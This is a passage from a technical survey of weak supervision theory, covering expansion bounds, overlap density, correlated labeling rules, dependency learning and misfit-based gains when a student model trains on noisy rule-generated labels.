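$$\mathrm{err}(f, y \mid S_i) \leq \frac{2\alpha_i}{1-2\alpha_i}\, P(\overline{R(f)} \mid S_i) + \mathrm{err}(f, \tilde{y} \mid S_i) + \alpha_i\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right).$$

The proof is short when there are two classes and the student is robust everywhere. Let $g$ be the share of correctly labeled examples that the student gets right, and $r$ the share of mislabeled examples that it gets right. The student disagrees with the weak labels when it spoils a correct one or corrects a wrong one:

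$$\mathrm{err}(f, \tilde{y}) = (1-\alpha)(1-g) + \alpha r .$$

Its true errors are the correct labels it spoils and the wrong ones it leaves uncorrected:

$$\mathrm{err}(f, y) = (1-\alpha)(1-g) + \alpha(1-r) = \mathrm{err}(f, \tilde{y}) + \alpha(1-2r).$$

Expansion provides a lower limit on $r$. At least a fraction $cg$ of the mislabeled examples are neighbors of correctly labeled examples that the student gets right. These neighbors share the same true label, and a robust student gives them the same prediction, so it gets the mislabeled ones right too. Hence $r \geq cg$. The second condition ensures that $g \geq 3/4$, because a student with a lower $g$ would disagree with the weak labels too often. So $r \geq 3c/4$, and substituting this into the last equation gives the bound.

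Without expansion, $r$ could be zero, and the bound would only be $\mathrm{err}(f, \tilde{y}) + \alpha$, which is never better than the weak labels.

### Correction in the film reviews

Lang and colleagues measured the quantities in the theorem on their film reviews. They assumed that the student was robust everywhere, which removes the first term of the bound. For the negative and positive reviews, the rest is

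$$0.12 + 0.11\,(1 - 1.5 \times 0.848) \approx 0.09, \qquad 0.29 + 0.33\,(1 - 1.5 \times 0.497) \approx 0.37 .$$

They also prove a tighter version, which uses the student's measured disagreement with the weak labels in place of the three-quarters threshold. With $c' = c/(1-\alpha+c\alpha)$ and a robust student, it is

$$\mathrm{err}(f, y) \leq \frac{\mathrm{err}(f, \tilde{y}) - \alpha(2c'-1)}{1-2c'\alpha} .$$

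| Covered reviews | Rule's error | Expansion $c$ | Disagreement with weak labels | Simple bound | Tighter bound | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.11 | 0.848 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Positive | 0.33 | 0.497 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

The disagreement and the student's error are the worst values from five runs. For negative reviews, both bounds are below the rule's error, and the student corrects the rule. For positive reviews, neither bound is below the rule's error, and the worst run is slightly less accurate than the rule. Lang and colleagues conclude that the theory can distinguish the two cases, but one success and one failure are only weak evidence for this. A bound of 37% also allows any lower error rate, so it doesn't predict failure, and the average run beat the rule by 2 points.

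The equation for true error helps explain the difference. If the two worst-run figures in each row come from the same run, the student corrected about 86% of the wrong labels on negative reviews and changed about 3% of the correct ones to wrong ones. On positive reviews, it corrected about 41% of the wrong labels and changed about 23% of the correct ones. Positive reviews have twice as many correct labels as wrong ones, so the student introduced slightly more errors there than it fixed.

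The 4% error for negative reviews is hard to reconcile with the paper's mean error of 4.5% over five runs, since the worst run can't be better than the mean. Given the reported standard deviation of 1.4 points, at least one run must have had an error just above 5%. The student is still much better than the rule, but the tighter bound may not quite hold without the robustness term.

That term distinguishes a good student from one that only copies the weak labels. The word-count classifier never disagrees with the weak labels, so with the same $c$, the shortened formula would give it an error of $0.11\,(1 - 1.5 \times 0.848)$, or about −3%, but its actual error is 10.5%. The full theorem avoids this contradiction because the classifier is far from robust, and changes its answer when a paraphrase replaces "incredible" with "horrible". The measured expansion is therefore informative only if the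 student is also robust, which Lang and colleagues assumed but didn't measure.

The result for negative reviews doesn't need perfect robustness. With the robustness term restored, the tighter bound stays below the rule's error until the student is non-robust on about a quarter of the covered negative reviews. There is almost no room for non-robustness on the positive reviews, because Condition 2 of the simple theorem allows a total of 29.05% there and disagreement alone accounts for about 29%.

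### Robustness on average

Strict robustness is hard to satisfy, since a student is non-robust at a review if its prediction changes on even one paraphrase. Lang and colleagues also prove versions of their theorems for students that are only robust on average. In these versions, a student is robust at $x$ if its prediction changes on at most a share $\tau$ of the neighbors of $x$.

If a student gives a random example and a random neighbor of that example different labels with probability $\gamma$, it fails this looser test on at most $\gamma/\tau$ of the examples. With $\gamma = 2\%$ and $\tau = 10\%$, the bound is 20%.

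In exchange, the data must satisfy a stronger form of expansion. A set may have a large neighborhood only because of a few unusual links, and a student could ignore those links while still agreeing with nearly all neighbors. The neighborhood must therefore stay large after removing any set of links with at most a share $\tau$ of the total weight, where links between more common examples weigh more. The film review experiment measured only ordinary expansion.

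This relaxation makes the theory more realistic. Lang and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Li and colleagues as evidence that adversarial training, which explicitly makes a model robust to small changes in its input, does little to improve correction or coverage expansion. Students also correct their labels without adversarial training.

### The bound for uncovered examples

Let $T_i$ be the uncovered examples whose true label is $i$. Theorem 4.2 has three conditions:

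1. For each possible student, the examples in $T_i$ where it is wrong but robust satisfy $(c,q)$-expansion on $(S_i^{good}, T_i)$.
2. The examples in $T_i$ where it is right and robust satisfy $(c,q)$-expansion on $(S_i^{bad}, T_i)$.
3. The trained student satisfies $\mathrm{err}(f, \tilde{y} \mid S_i) + P(\overline{R(f)} \mid T_i) < c\,(1-q-\alpha_i)$.

Its error on the uncovered examples is then at most

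$$\left(1 + \frac{\alpha_i}{1-2\alpha_i}\right) P(\overline{R(f)} \mid T_i) + \max\left(q,\; \frac{\mathrm{err}(f, \tilde{y} \mid S_i) - c\alpha_i}{c\,(1-2\alpha_i)}\right).$$

The proof turns errors on uncovered examples into disagreements on covered ones. Suppose a robust student gets a share $u$ of the uncovered examples wrong. It also gets their correctly labeled neighbors wrong, and so disagrees with those weak labels. Where it gets uncovered examples right, it also gets their mislabeled neighbors right, and disagrees with those weak labels too. If both sets are large enough to expand, its total disagreement is at least

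$$c\,\big[(1-\alpha)u + \alpha(1-u)\big] .$$

Solving for $u$ gives the fraction in the theorem. A student that fits the weak labels reasonably well can't make many mistakes on the uncovered examples, even though it never trained on them.

In the film reviews, the two kinds of expansion differ a lot. The table again gives worst-run errors and leaves out non-robust reviews.

| Uncovered reviews | Expansion to correctly labeled reviews | Expansion to mislabeled reviews | Bound | Student's error |
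|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.16 | 0.98 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Positive | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.29 |

Both bounds are better than random guessing. They come from a version of the theorem that allows a separate expansion factor for each direction. Theorem 4.2 uses only one factor, which must be the smaller of the two, and would give bounds of about 0.82 and 0.58.

The bound for negative reviews is fragile. Even if $q$ is zero, Condition 3 limits disagreement and non-robustness together to $0.16 \times 0.89$, or about 14%. Disagreement is already 12%, so the student can be non-robust on only about 2% of the uncovered negative reviews. Each percentage point of non-robustness also raises the bound by about four points. The student's actual error of 16% is good evidence of coverage expansion, but it doesn't show that the theorem's conditions hold.

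### How Lang and colleagues measured expansion

Real datasets rarely contain two reviews that are paraphrases of each other, so Lang and colleagues generated the neighbors. For a mislabeled review, they used the following procedure:

1. A paraphrase model rewrites the review without "horrible" or "incredible". The burden review becomes "Watching it was a burden", which the rule doesn't cover.
2. GPT-4 rewrites that version with the opposite word, producing "a horrible burden", which the rule labels correctly.
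3. A classifier trained on clean labels checks the sentiment, and they discard paraphrases that seem to change it.

They trained a student on each of five random subsets of the covered reviews. To estimate $c$, they divided each student's accuracy on the paraphrases of mislabeled reviews by its accuracy on correctly labeled reviews, then kept the lowest of the five ratios. The value of 0.848 for negative reviews means that, in the worst run, the student was about 85% as accurate on these paraphrases as on reviews the rule had labeled correctly.

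This estimate could be too low or too high. One paraphrase per review can miss neighbors, which makes $c$ look too small. The five students are a tiny sample of those that training could produce, and another might have a lower ratio, so the reported minimum may be too high. Lang and colleagues describe their search for the worst set as a heuristic.

They prove that a finite sample can show expansion in the whole population, with an error that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. But the rule mislabels only about 100 negative and 165 positive reviews in a test set of 25,000, and the student has hundreds of weights. With so few mislabeled reviews and so many weights, the theorem's error bound is more than 16 for a quantity that can't exceed 1.

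The procedure also can't predict whether weak supervision will work for a project, because it requires trained students, clean labels to identify the rule's mistakes, and a classifier trained on clean labels to check the paraphrases. Someone with all of these could measure the student's accuracy directly. Lang and colleagues present the measurements as evidence for their assumptions. They propose no new training method, but they suggest looking for a combination of neighborhoods and students that expands well, then training the student to fit the weak labels while staying as robust as possible.

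The evidence comes from one dataset, one rule and one pretrained representation. Paraphrases are natural neighbors for film reviews, but it's less clear what should count as a neighbor of a census record.

### The earlier bound for self-training

The expansion argument builds on a result about self-training, where an earlier model acts as the teacher. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, define neighbors through small perturbations or altered copies of an example. In their theorem, $c$ is how many times larger a set's neighborhood is than the set itself, and it must exceed 3. The student minimizes a weighted sum of its disagreement with the teacher and its non-robustness. If neighbors always share a true label, then

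$$\mathrm{err}(f, y) \leq \frac{2}{c-1}\,\mathrm{err}(\tilde{y}, y) .$$

When $c = 5$, the student makes at most half as many errors as its teacher. According to the survey *Self-Training* (2022), Wei and colleagues tested the expansion assumption using a generative adversarial network, a model that produces artificial examples.

Their theorem doesn't transfer well to sparse rules. It requires the teacher to be wrong on less than a third of each class, and Lang and colleagues point out that an abstention would count as an error. A rule would therefore have to cover more than two thirds of each class, but the two-word rule covers only 6% of the reviews. The weights in the training objective also depend on the expansion $c$, so one would need to know $c$ before training.

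Restricting the comparison to covered reviews solves the coverage problem, but Wei and colleagues' argument still doesn't apply to the positive reviews. It requires mislabeled examples to expand into correctly labeled ones by a factor of more than $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$. The measured factor is 0.17 for negative reviews, above the required 0.12, but 0.32 for positive reviews, below the required 0.49. Lang and colleagues' theorem uses expansion in the opposite direction, and its tighter version works with any positive factor. It therefore gives a bound for the positive reviews too, but the bound is too weak to show that the student outperforms the rule. The guarantee for co-training, in which the rule and the student see different inputs, is a special case of their theorem.

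### Overlap density

Expansion describes the links between examples without explaining what creates them. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024) propose that the links come from examples that contain both a cue the labeler can use and a cue only the student can use. The spam comment that mentions "check out" and also asks readers to subscribe is one. Overlap density is the share of examples that contain both kinds of cue.

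Shin and colleagues call the labeler's cues easy and the others hard. They assume that every example's features split into these two parts, that the weak labeler can't use the hard part, and that its error rate is much lower on examples with an easy cue ($\varepsilon_1$) than on examples without one ($\varepsilon_2$). Labels on hard-only examples are then too noisy for the student to learn much from them. If a dataset has 10,000 weakly labeled comments but only 200 contain both cues, the student in effect has 200 examples from which to learn the hard cue.

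They connect this account to expansion with a bound on hard-only examples. It assumes that correctly labeled overlap examples expand to mislabeled hard-only ones by a factor $c$, and that the student disagrees with the weak labels on at most $1-q-\varepsilon_1$ of the overlap examples. If the student is robust and agrees with all the correct labels on overlap examples, the bound is

$$\mathrm{err}(f, y \mid \text{hard only}) \leq \mathrm{err}(f, \tilde{y} \mid \text{hard only}) + \varepsilon_2\,(1-2c) .$$

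Suppose the weak labels are wrong on 40% of the hard-only examples, $c$ is 0.8, and the student disagrees with 35% of those labels. The student's true error is then at most $0.35 + 0.4 \times (-0.6) = 0.11$.

The overlap density doesn't appear in this bound. It matters only through the separate argument about how many useful examples the student gets, so the theorem doesn't show how accuracy should rise with density.

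The correction bound also fits simple keyword rules poorly. A rule that abstains without its keyword never mislabels a hard-only example, because it doesn't label those examples at all. For such rules, the account mainly explains coverage expansion, for which Shin and colleagues prove a second bound. With a robust student and a small enough $q$, the error on uncovered hard-only examples is at most

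$$\frac{\mathrm{err}(f, \tilde{y} \mid \text{overlap})}{c\,(1-\varepsilon_1)} .$$

If the student disagrees with 5% of the labels on overlap examples, $c$ is 0.5 and $\varepsilon_1$ is 0.1, the result is about 11%. The burden review differs because it contains the rule's keyword, which is misleading there. Under Shin and colleagues' basic account, the student should make about as many errors as the labeler on examples that have only the easy cue. The account doesn't cover cues that point in opposite directions.

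### Experiments on overlap

In a synthetic test, Shin and colleagues started with 100 easy-only and 100 hard-only examples and added overlap examples five at a time. They hid the hard features from the weak model. As overlap increased, the student improved most on hard-only examples, where the weak model could only guess. With little overlap, the student did worse than the weak model on the other examples because the noisy labels on hard-only examples interfered with its training.

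Real data don't come with labels showing which examples contain easy or hard cues, so Shin and colleagues estimate this. They first classify an example as hard-only if the weak labeler's confidence is low. Among the rest, they classify an example as overlap if its representation is similar enough to that of a hard-only example. They set the confidence and similarity thresholds with an automatic method that finds abrupt changes in a sequence of scores.

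They applied this to nine WRENCH datasets, with Snorkel's label model as the weak labeler and a small neural network with four layers as the student. By choosing which examples to train on, they varied the estimated share of overlap examples from 0% to 100%. The student generally improved as the share increased. They describe three outcomes, each of which they found among their datasets:

- With too little overlap, or overlap too noisy to detect reliably, the student does worse than the label model.
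- With a moderate amount, it roughly matches the label model or does slightly better.
- With a lot, it comes close to the same network trained on clean labels.

These results extend the evidence well beyond one pair of words, but increasing the share of overlap examples adds examples with both cues and also removes those on which the label model was least confident, whose weak labels are probably the least accurate. Some of the improvement may therefore come from more accurate labels. Comparing overlap examples with easy-only examples whose labels are equally accurate would separate the two effects.

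The three outcomes are also too flexible to be a strict test. If a student fails to improve, the cause could be too little overlap or poor detection, and the detection method can't determine which. A better test would be to predict the outcome for a new dataset before training.

Shin and colleagues suggest collecting more unlabeled data from sources with high overlap. Their selection method estimates the overlap in each source, then samples mostly from the best one and occasionally from the others. It worked in a synthetic test and on some language model tasks, but they didn't test it with labeling functions.

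### Disagreement and the amount of training data

*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) instead explains the student's gain by how much it disagrees with its teacher. For error rates in a two-class task, however, the student gains only if more than half of its disagreements are corrections. In the film reviews, the student disagreed with the rule much more often on positive reviews than on negative ones, yet did worse on the positive ones. This doesn't refute the 2025 result, which concerns other measures of loss, but it shows why a theory of label correction has to account for which labels the student rejects.

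The amount of training data also affects whether a student outperforms its labels. The expansion bounds concern the student's disagreement with the weak labels across the whole population, so a student can fit every label in its training sample and still correct errors on new examples. In *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), a strong model trained on 75 examples labeled by a weaker one fit those labels perfectly and was about as accurate as the weak model on test data. With 2,000 examples, it became more accurate than the weak model. The paper attributes this to benign overfitting, in which the student memorizes its training labels without much harm to its other predictions. With 20,000 examples, it improved early in training, then got worse.

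## Rule errors that the end model learns to reproduce

More weakly labeled data improves an end model only if the errors in the labels tend to cancel out, and two kinds of error don't. The first occurs when several rules make the same mistakes. The label model can then treat their agreement as evidence of accuracy and give the end model bad labels, though better modeling of the votes can fix this. The second kind follows a pattern in the text. Better modeling of the votes can't fix these errors, because the end model can learn the pattern, and it learns it more exactly with more data.

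### Rules that make the same mistakes

Ratner and colleagues describe an extreme case in their 2017 paper on Snorkel. Ten rules vote on every example. Five of them always agree with each other and are right half the time. The other five are right 99% of the time and err independently. If a label model assumes that all ten rules are independent, it estimates an accuracy of 100% for the five identical rules and 50% for the good ones.

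Such a label model can explain agreement between rules only by supposing that they all follow the true label. Suppose it takes the shared vote of the identical rules as the true label. Those five rules are then always right and the other five are coin tosses, so with two equally common classes, every row of votes has a probability of

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1^5 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 = \tfrac{1}{64} \approx 0.016 .$$

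With the real accuracies, the model has to treat the five identical votes as five separate coin tosses that happened to match. A typical row then has a probability of

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 \times 0.76 \approx 0.012 ,$$

where 0.76 is the geometric mean of the probability of the good rules' votes. The difference is small for one row, but over 100 examples the wrong explanation makes the votes about a trillion times more probable. Maximum likelihood therefore selects it, and more unlabeled data makes the mistake more certain.

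The weak labels then match the identical rules' votes and are right half the time. Majority vote with ties broken at random would be right about 74% of the time. The agreement formula from *Fast and Three-rious* has the same weakness. If rules 1 and 2 are copies, then $E[\lambda_1\lambda_2] = 1$ and $E[\lambda_1\lambda_3] = E[\lambda_2\lambda_3]$, so the formula gives $a_1^2 = 1$ however inaccurate the copies are (unless they are unrelated to rule 3, in which case it divides zero by zero).

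Milder versions are common. Ratner and colleagues saw users write several variations of one text pattern, apply similar rules to the raw words and to their dictionary forms, and draw on overlapping databases. *Learning the Structure of Generative Models without Labeled Data* (Bach, He and colleagues, 2017) describes a project in which every rule that used the words of a sentence had a counterpart that used their dictionary forms. The two were often identical, and performance dropped significantly. Bach, He and colleagues also added copies of a random rule to a task of finding chemicals that cause diseases, and a label model that assumed the rules were independent grew more confident that the random votes were accurate.

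### Learning which rules depend on each other

Bach and colleagues detect such dependencies from the votes alone. Their method takes one rule at a time and predicts its votes from those of the other rules, summing over the possible true labels. For rule $j$, it minimizes

$$-\sum_i \log \sum_{y} p_\theta\big(\lambda_j(x_i),\, y \mid \lambda_{\setminus j}(x_i)\big) + \epsilon \lVert \theta \rVert_1 ,$$

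where $\lambda_{\setminus j}$ stands for the votes of all the other rules and $\theta$ contains a weight for each possible dependency. The last term penalizes every nonzero weight, so a dependency survives only if it improves the predictions enough. Those with weights above $\epsilon$ go into the label model.

The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of rules $n$, but Bach and colleagues prove that the number of unlabeled examples needed to find which pairs are dependent grows only as $n \log n$. Their simulations needed about $750\, d \log n$ examples, where $d$ is the largest number of dependencies that affect any one rule, including its link to the true label. For 100 rules with $d = 2$, that is about 6,900 examples.

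The largest of the three gains on real tasks was in tagging diseases in scientific abstracts. That task had 233 rules, most of which looked up terms in parts of the same disease ontology. Modeling 315 correlations between rules raised F1 from 66.3 to 68.9. Precision rose by 7.6 points and recall fell by 3.5, perhaps because overlapping lookups no longer counted as separate evidence for a disease. The other two tasks, with 33 and 12 rules, gained 1.3 and 0.6 F1 points.

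Varma, Sala and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Dependency Structures for Weak Supervision Models*, find all the dependencies at once. They start from $\Sigma_O$, the covariance matrix of the votes, which records how each pair of rules varies together. Its inverse splits into two parts:

$$\Sigma_O^{-1} = K_O - z z^\top .$$

The off-diagonal entries of $K_O$ are nonzero only for pairs of rules that depend on each other directly, so most of them should be zero. The vector $z$ represents the effect of the hidden true label, which links every rule to every other. Robust principal component analysis separates a sparse matrix like $K_O$ from a low-rank one like $zz^\top$, and the nonzero off-diagonal entries of the recovered $K_O$ show which rules depend on each other.

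The table gives the F1 of the same end model trained on four sets of weak labels.

| Task | Rules | Majority vote | Independent rules | Dependencies from Bach and colleagues | Dependencies from Varma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone tumors in X-rays | 17 | 65.7 | 67.3 | 67.8 | 72.0 |
| CDR | 33 | 47.7 | 54.6 | 55.9 | 56.8 |
| Film genres | 5 | 55.2 | 58.8 | 60.2 | 62.7 |
| People in photographs | 3 | 58.0 | 59.5 | 59.5 | 63.9 |

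Unlike in WRENCH, majority vote is the worst choice on every task. In the X-ray task, the method found two groups of three rules, one based on the sharpness of the tumor's edge and the other on the tumor's shape. These groups make sense, which is some evidence that the method found real dependencies. But the theory behind the method guarantees a unique split only with at least 41 rules, even if no rule depends on more than one other. The four tasks have between 3 and 33 rules, so the guarantee doesn't apply to any of them.

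Modeling more dependencies can also hurt. On CDR, Ratner and colleagues found that the label model improved as they added correlations, then began to overfit. They stop just before the number of selected correlations rises sharply, which improved F1 by 0.7 points on that task. The 2021 paper on misspecified dependency structures bounds how much the wrong dependencies can harm the end model. The survey by Zhang and colleagues describes another approach, which infers dependencies from the rules' source code instead of their votes.

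All of these methods model how the votes relate to one another, so none can detect a mistake that every rule makes, or one made by the only rule that votes.

### Mistakes that follow a pattern in the text

Varma and colleagues mention a rule that finds married couples by looking for the word "married". It mislabels a sentence saying that Bob and Alice were meant to get married in 2018 but postponed the wedding for three years. If the rule labels every postponed wedding as a marriage, an end model that can recognize these sentences will learn to do the same. For the end model to learn the right answer, some other rule would have to vote "not married" on similar sentences, for instance because they contain the word "fiancé".

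An end model can learn a rule's error even if the rule isn't wrong every time. With enough data, an end model that recognizes a group of similar examples but can't tell them apart predicts whichever weak label is more common in the group. If 30% of the weak labels in a group are wrong, most of the labels in a sample of 11 training examples will be wrong about 8% of the time. With 101 examples, this almost never happens. If 70% are wrong, it happens about 92% of the time with 11 examples and almost always with 101. More data therefore removes errors from the first group and adds them to the second.

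An end model can be more accurate than its weak labels overall but less accurate than them on a subgroup. Suppose 10% of the covered examples are sentences about postponed weddings, and none of those couples are married. The weak labels are right on 30% of these sentences and 95% of the others, and within each group the text doesn't predict which labels are wrong.

| Sentences | Share | Weak labels right | End model right, with unlimited data |
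|---|---|---|---|
| Postponed weddings | 10% | 30% | 0% |
| All others | 90% | 95% | 100% |
| All covered | 100% | 88.5% | 90% |

The end model meets the definition of label correction, but it is now wrong about every postponed wedding. Most benchmark scores in earlier sections would hide these errors because they are averages over a whole test set.

In the film reviews that Lang and colleagues used, the rule's errors were concentrated in one class, the positive reviews. The end model built on SentenceBERT gained more accuracy on negative reviews, where the rule was already more accurate, so the gap between the classes grew from about 22 points to 26. The rule was still right on most reviews in both classes, so this isn't the collapse shown in the table above.

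### What a linear student passes on

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, calculate how much of a supervisor's error a student passes on. They were studying language models trained by weaker ones, but their theorem puts no conditions on the supervisor, so it could be a rule or a label model. The student predicts numbers and minimizes squared error. Let $f$ be the truth, $g$ the weak label and $s$ the trained student, and write $d(a,b) = E[(a(x)-b(x))^2]$ for the mean squared difference between two functions. The theorem states that

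$$d(s,f) \leq d(g,f) - d(s,g) .$$

The student's error is smaller than the supervisor's by at least $d(s,g)$, which measures how badly the student fits its own training labels. Charikar and colleagues call this quantity the misfit.

The theorem assumes that the student is the best fit to the weak labels within its class of models, measured over the whole population. It also assumes that the class contains the true function and is convex, meaning that a weighted average of any two models in the class is also in the class. All weighted sums of a fixed set of features form such a class, which covers the common practice of training only the last layer of a pretrained network.

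The proof moves the student a small step $t$ toward the truth. By convexity, the result is still a possible student, so it can't fit the weak labels better than $s$ does. The change in fit is therefore at least zero:

$$2t\,E[(f-s)(s-g)] + t^2 d(s,f) \geq 0 .$$

Dividing by $t$ and letting it shrink to zero shows that $E[(f-s)(s-g)] \geq 0$. Since

$$d(g,f) = d(s,f) + d(s,g) + 2E[(f-s)(s-g)] ,$$

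the supervisor's error is at least the sum of the student's error and the misfit. If the student's class consists of all weighted sums of some features, the step can go in either direction, so the last term is zero and the inequality becomes an equality. This is Pythagoras' theorem, with the supervisor's error as the hypotenuse. The gain is then exactly the part of the supervisor's error that the student can't represent.

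For example, suppose two rules are each wrong on 30% of examples. With the classes written as $+1$ and $-1$, each rule has a mean squared error of $0.3 \times 2^2 = 1.2$. The first rule's errors are unrelated to the student's features. The student's best prediction is then $0.4f$, the average label, so its squared error is $0.6^2 = 0.36$ and the misfit is 0.84. Its predictions are always right when rounded to the nearer class. The second rule's errors follow a pattern that the student's features can express exactly, so the student fits the labels perfectly. The misfit is zero, and the student keeps the full error of 1.2.

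Charikar and colleagues report that the measured gain closely matched the misfit in experiments on synthetic and real data. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* extends the result to other losses, including the cross-entropy loss that most classifiers use, with Kullback–Leibler divergence as the misfit.

Measuring the misfit requires no clean labels, so the theorem seems to offer a way to check for improvement without them, but only if the student can represent the truth. Charikar and colleagues also prove a version in which the student can only approximate the truth to within a squared error of $\varepsilon$. This version adds a term of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, plus terms for finite data that shrink only as $n^{-1/4}$. With an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01, the first term is on the order of 0.1, which could cancel a small gain.

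### Choosing between several supervisors

A project with many rules also has to decide how much to trust each one. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, extend the linear theory to this problem. Supervisor $j$ predicts $g_j = f + e_j$, where $e_j$ is its error. The student trains on a weighted average of the supervisors' predictions, with weights that add up to 1. In the main case, the student's class again consists of weighted sums of features. $P$ is the operation that keeps the part of a function that the student can represent, and $Q$ keeps the rest. The student's mean squared error and its gain over the weighted average it learned from are

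$$R_S(w) = A + w^\top \Gamma_{\parallel} w , \qquad G(w) = w^\top \Gamma_{\perp} w - A .$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $w$ | The weights $w_1, \dots, w_m$ on the $m$ supervisors |
| $A = E[(Qf)^2]$ | The part of the truth the student can't represent, which is also its error after training on unlimited clean labels |
| $\Gamma_{\parallel}$ | A table of numbers with entry $E[Pe_j \cdot Pe_k]$ in row $j$ and column $k$, for the parts of the errors that the student copies |
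| $\Gamma_{\perp}$ | The same table for the parts it filters out, with entries $E[Qe_j \cdot Qe_k]$ |
| $w^\top \Gamma w$ | The sum of $w_j w_k \Gamma_{jk}$ over all pairs of supervisors, including each one paired with itself |

The student reproduces every error it can represent and drops the rest. Its own limitations add an error of $A$, so it beats the weighted average only if the errors it drops are larger than $A$. With one supervisor and $A = 0$, the gain equals the misfit, as in Charikar and colleagues' result.

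Suppose $A = 0$ and two supervisors have unrelated errors. Supervisor 1 has a squared error of 10, of which the student can represent only 1. Supervisor 2 has a squared error of 4, all of which the student can represent. Supervisor 2 is more accurate, but a student trained on it has an error of 4, compared with 1 for a student trained on supervisor 1. The weights that make the combined labels most accurate are 2/7 and 5/7, and a student trained on those labels has an error of 2.12. The best weights for the student are 4/5 and 1/5, which reduce its error to 0.80.

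A label model weights rules by their estimated accuracies, so even with perfect estimates it can choose the wrong weights for the student. Knowing every correlation between the errors doesn't solve this, because the correlations determine only the sum $\Sigma = \Gamma_{\parallel} + \Gamma_{\perp}$. Li and Cai prove that the same $\Sigma$ is compatible with any student error from $A$ to $A + w^\top \Sigma w$, as long as there are enough dimensions both inside and outside the student's class.

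Their simplest example has two supervisors with squared errors of 8 and 2, averaging 5. A separate student trains on each supervisor, and $A$ is 2. In one case the student can represent only the smaller error, and in the other only the larger one.

| Supervisor | Its own error | Student's error if it copies only the smaller error | Student's error if it copies only the larger error |
|---|---|---|---|
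| Less accurate | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| More accurate | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Average | 5 | 3 | 6 |

The students' average error is 3 in one world and 6 in the other, although each supervisor is equally accurate in both. A different supervisor is also better to learn from in each world. Ranking rules by accuracy would therefore pick the worse supervisor to learn from in the first world.

### Why some clean labels are necessary

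Someone choosing between rules would need to know which world they are in, and Li and Cai show that unlabeled data can't always settle this. Take three independent coin tosses $u$, $z$ and $v$, each equal to $+1$ or $-1$. The student can use $u$ and $z$ but not $v$, and the two supervisors predict

$$g_1 = 2u + z + v , \qquad g_2 = -2u + z - v .$$

The true function is either $f_+ = \tfrac{1}{2}u + v$ or its opposite, $f_- = -\tfrac{1}{2}u - v$. In both cases, the supervisors make the same predictions and produce the same students, $2u + z$ and $-2u + z$. No amount of unlabeled data can distinguish the two cases.

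If the truth is $f_+$, supervisor 1 has an error of 3.25 and its student has an error of 4.25, so using the supervisor directly is better. If the truth is $f_-$, the supervisor's error is 11.25 and the student's is 8.25, so training the student helps. The misfit is 1 in both cases, but the gain is $-1$ in the first and 3 in the second. The misfit doesn't predict the gain here because the student can't represent the $v$ in the truth.

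The best weights are also reversed, at 5/8 and 3/8 for $f_+$ and 3/8 and 5/8 for $f_-$. Using the best weights gives a student error of 2, and using the reversed weights gives 3. Equal weights give 2.25 in both worlds, which is 0.25 above the best error, and Li and Cai prove that no method without clean labels can guarantee a smaller expected gap.

The example is less typical of labeling functions than it may seem, because in each world one supervisor's predictions are negatively correlated with the truth. Label models usually assume that rules are better than chance, which would rule out both worlds. Li and Cai also consider an assumption closer to those of label models, that with at least three supervisors, each one's noise is unrelated to what the student learns from the others. Unlabeled data then determine everything needed to choose the weights except one number, which can be estimated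 from a few clean labels. But unlabeled data still don't reveal whether the student beats its supervisors, and Li and Cai's assumption is stronger than the usual one that rules err independently.

Because the student is linear, training it on a mixture of labels gives the same result as training one student per supervisor and mixing their predictions. One can therefore train all the students first and use $n$ clean labels only to choose the mixture. The expected excess error from choosing imperfect weights is at most

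$$\frac{v_0^2\,(m-1)}{n} ,$$

where $v_0^2$ bounds the average squared size of the clean labels for any given input. With labels of $+1$ and $-1$, $v_0^2$ is 1, so ten supervisors and 90 clean labels give a bound of 0.1. The bound doesn't depend on how many features the student has, which could be thousands. A project might still do better by training on those labels directly. Li and Cai find that weak supervisors are worth using when clean labels are few compared with the effective number of features the task requires, and when the best mixture captures most of the truth.

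Li and Cai's paper is a preprint. Its guarantees cover squared error and a linear learner that treats all supervisors alike, such as the last layer of a frozen network. They don't cover full fine-tuning, in which the student's features change during training and may change differently for each set of labels. The theory also requires a number from every supervisor on every example, but labeling functions sometimes abstain. Counting an abstention as zero would satisfy the formulas but treat the abstention as an error.

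All of Li and Cai's experiments use synthetic data. In one experiment, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when the errors had no particular direction and 0.34 when they were structured. Li and Cai leave open how often real supervisors resemble the structured case.

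## Rules and models that see different inputs

An end model can copy a rule's mistakes only if it can detect what triggers them. Giving the rules and the model different inputs can hide the trigger. In radiology, people write rules for the text of a doctor's report, and the end model learns from the image that the report describes. If a rule wrongly labels "no sign of pneumonia" as pneumonia, the image model can't learn the same mistake, because its input doesn't include the report's text. Snorkel DryBell's end models similarly learned from resources that were too slow to use in production.

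Since the rules can't label an X-ray that has no report yet, beating them on new images means little. Three comparisons are still possible:

- Train the same network on hand labels, to measure how much accuracy the weak labels cost.
- Train the same network on two sets of weak labels, to find out which set is better for training.
- Score the image model and its weak labels against expert readings of past images that have reports, to test label correction.

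Published results mostly compare one image model with another, which can't reveal label correction.

### Snorkel's two cases

The 2017 chest X-ray classifier by Ratner and colleagues had an AUC of 72.0, about 4 points below that of a classifier trained on hand labels. AUC measures how well a classifier ranks abnormal images above normal ones. The dataset had only 3,851 pairs of images and reports. Training on a plain average of the rules' votes, instead of weighting them, lowered the AUC to 67.0.

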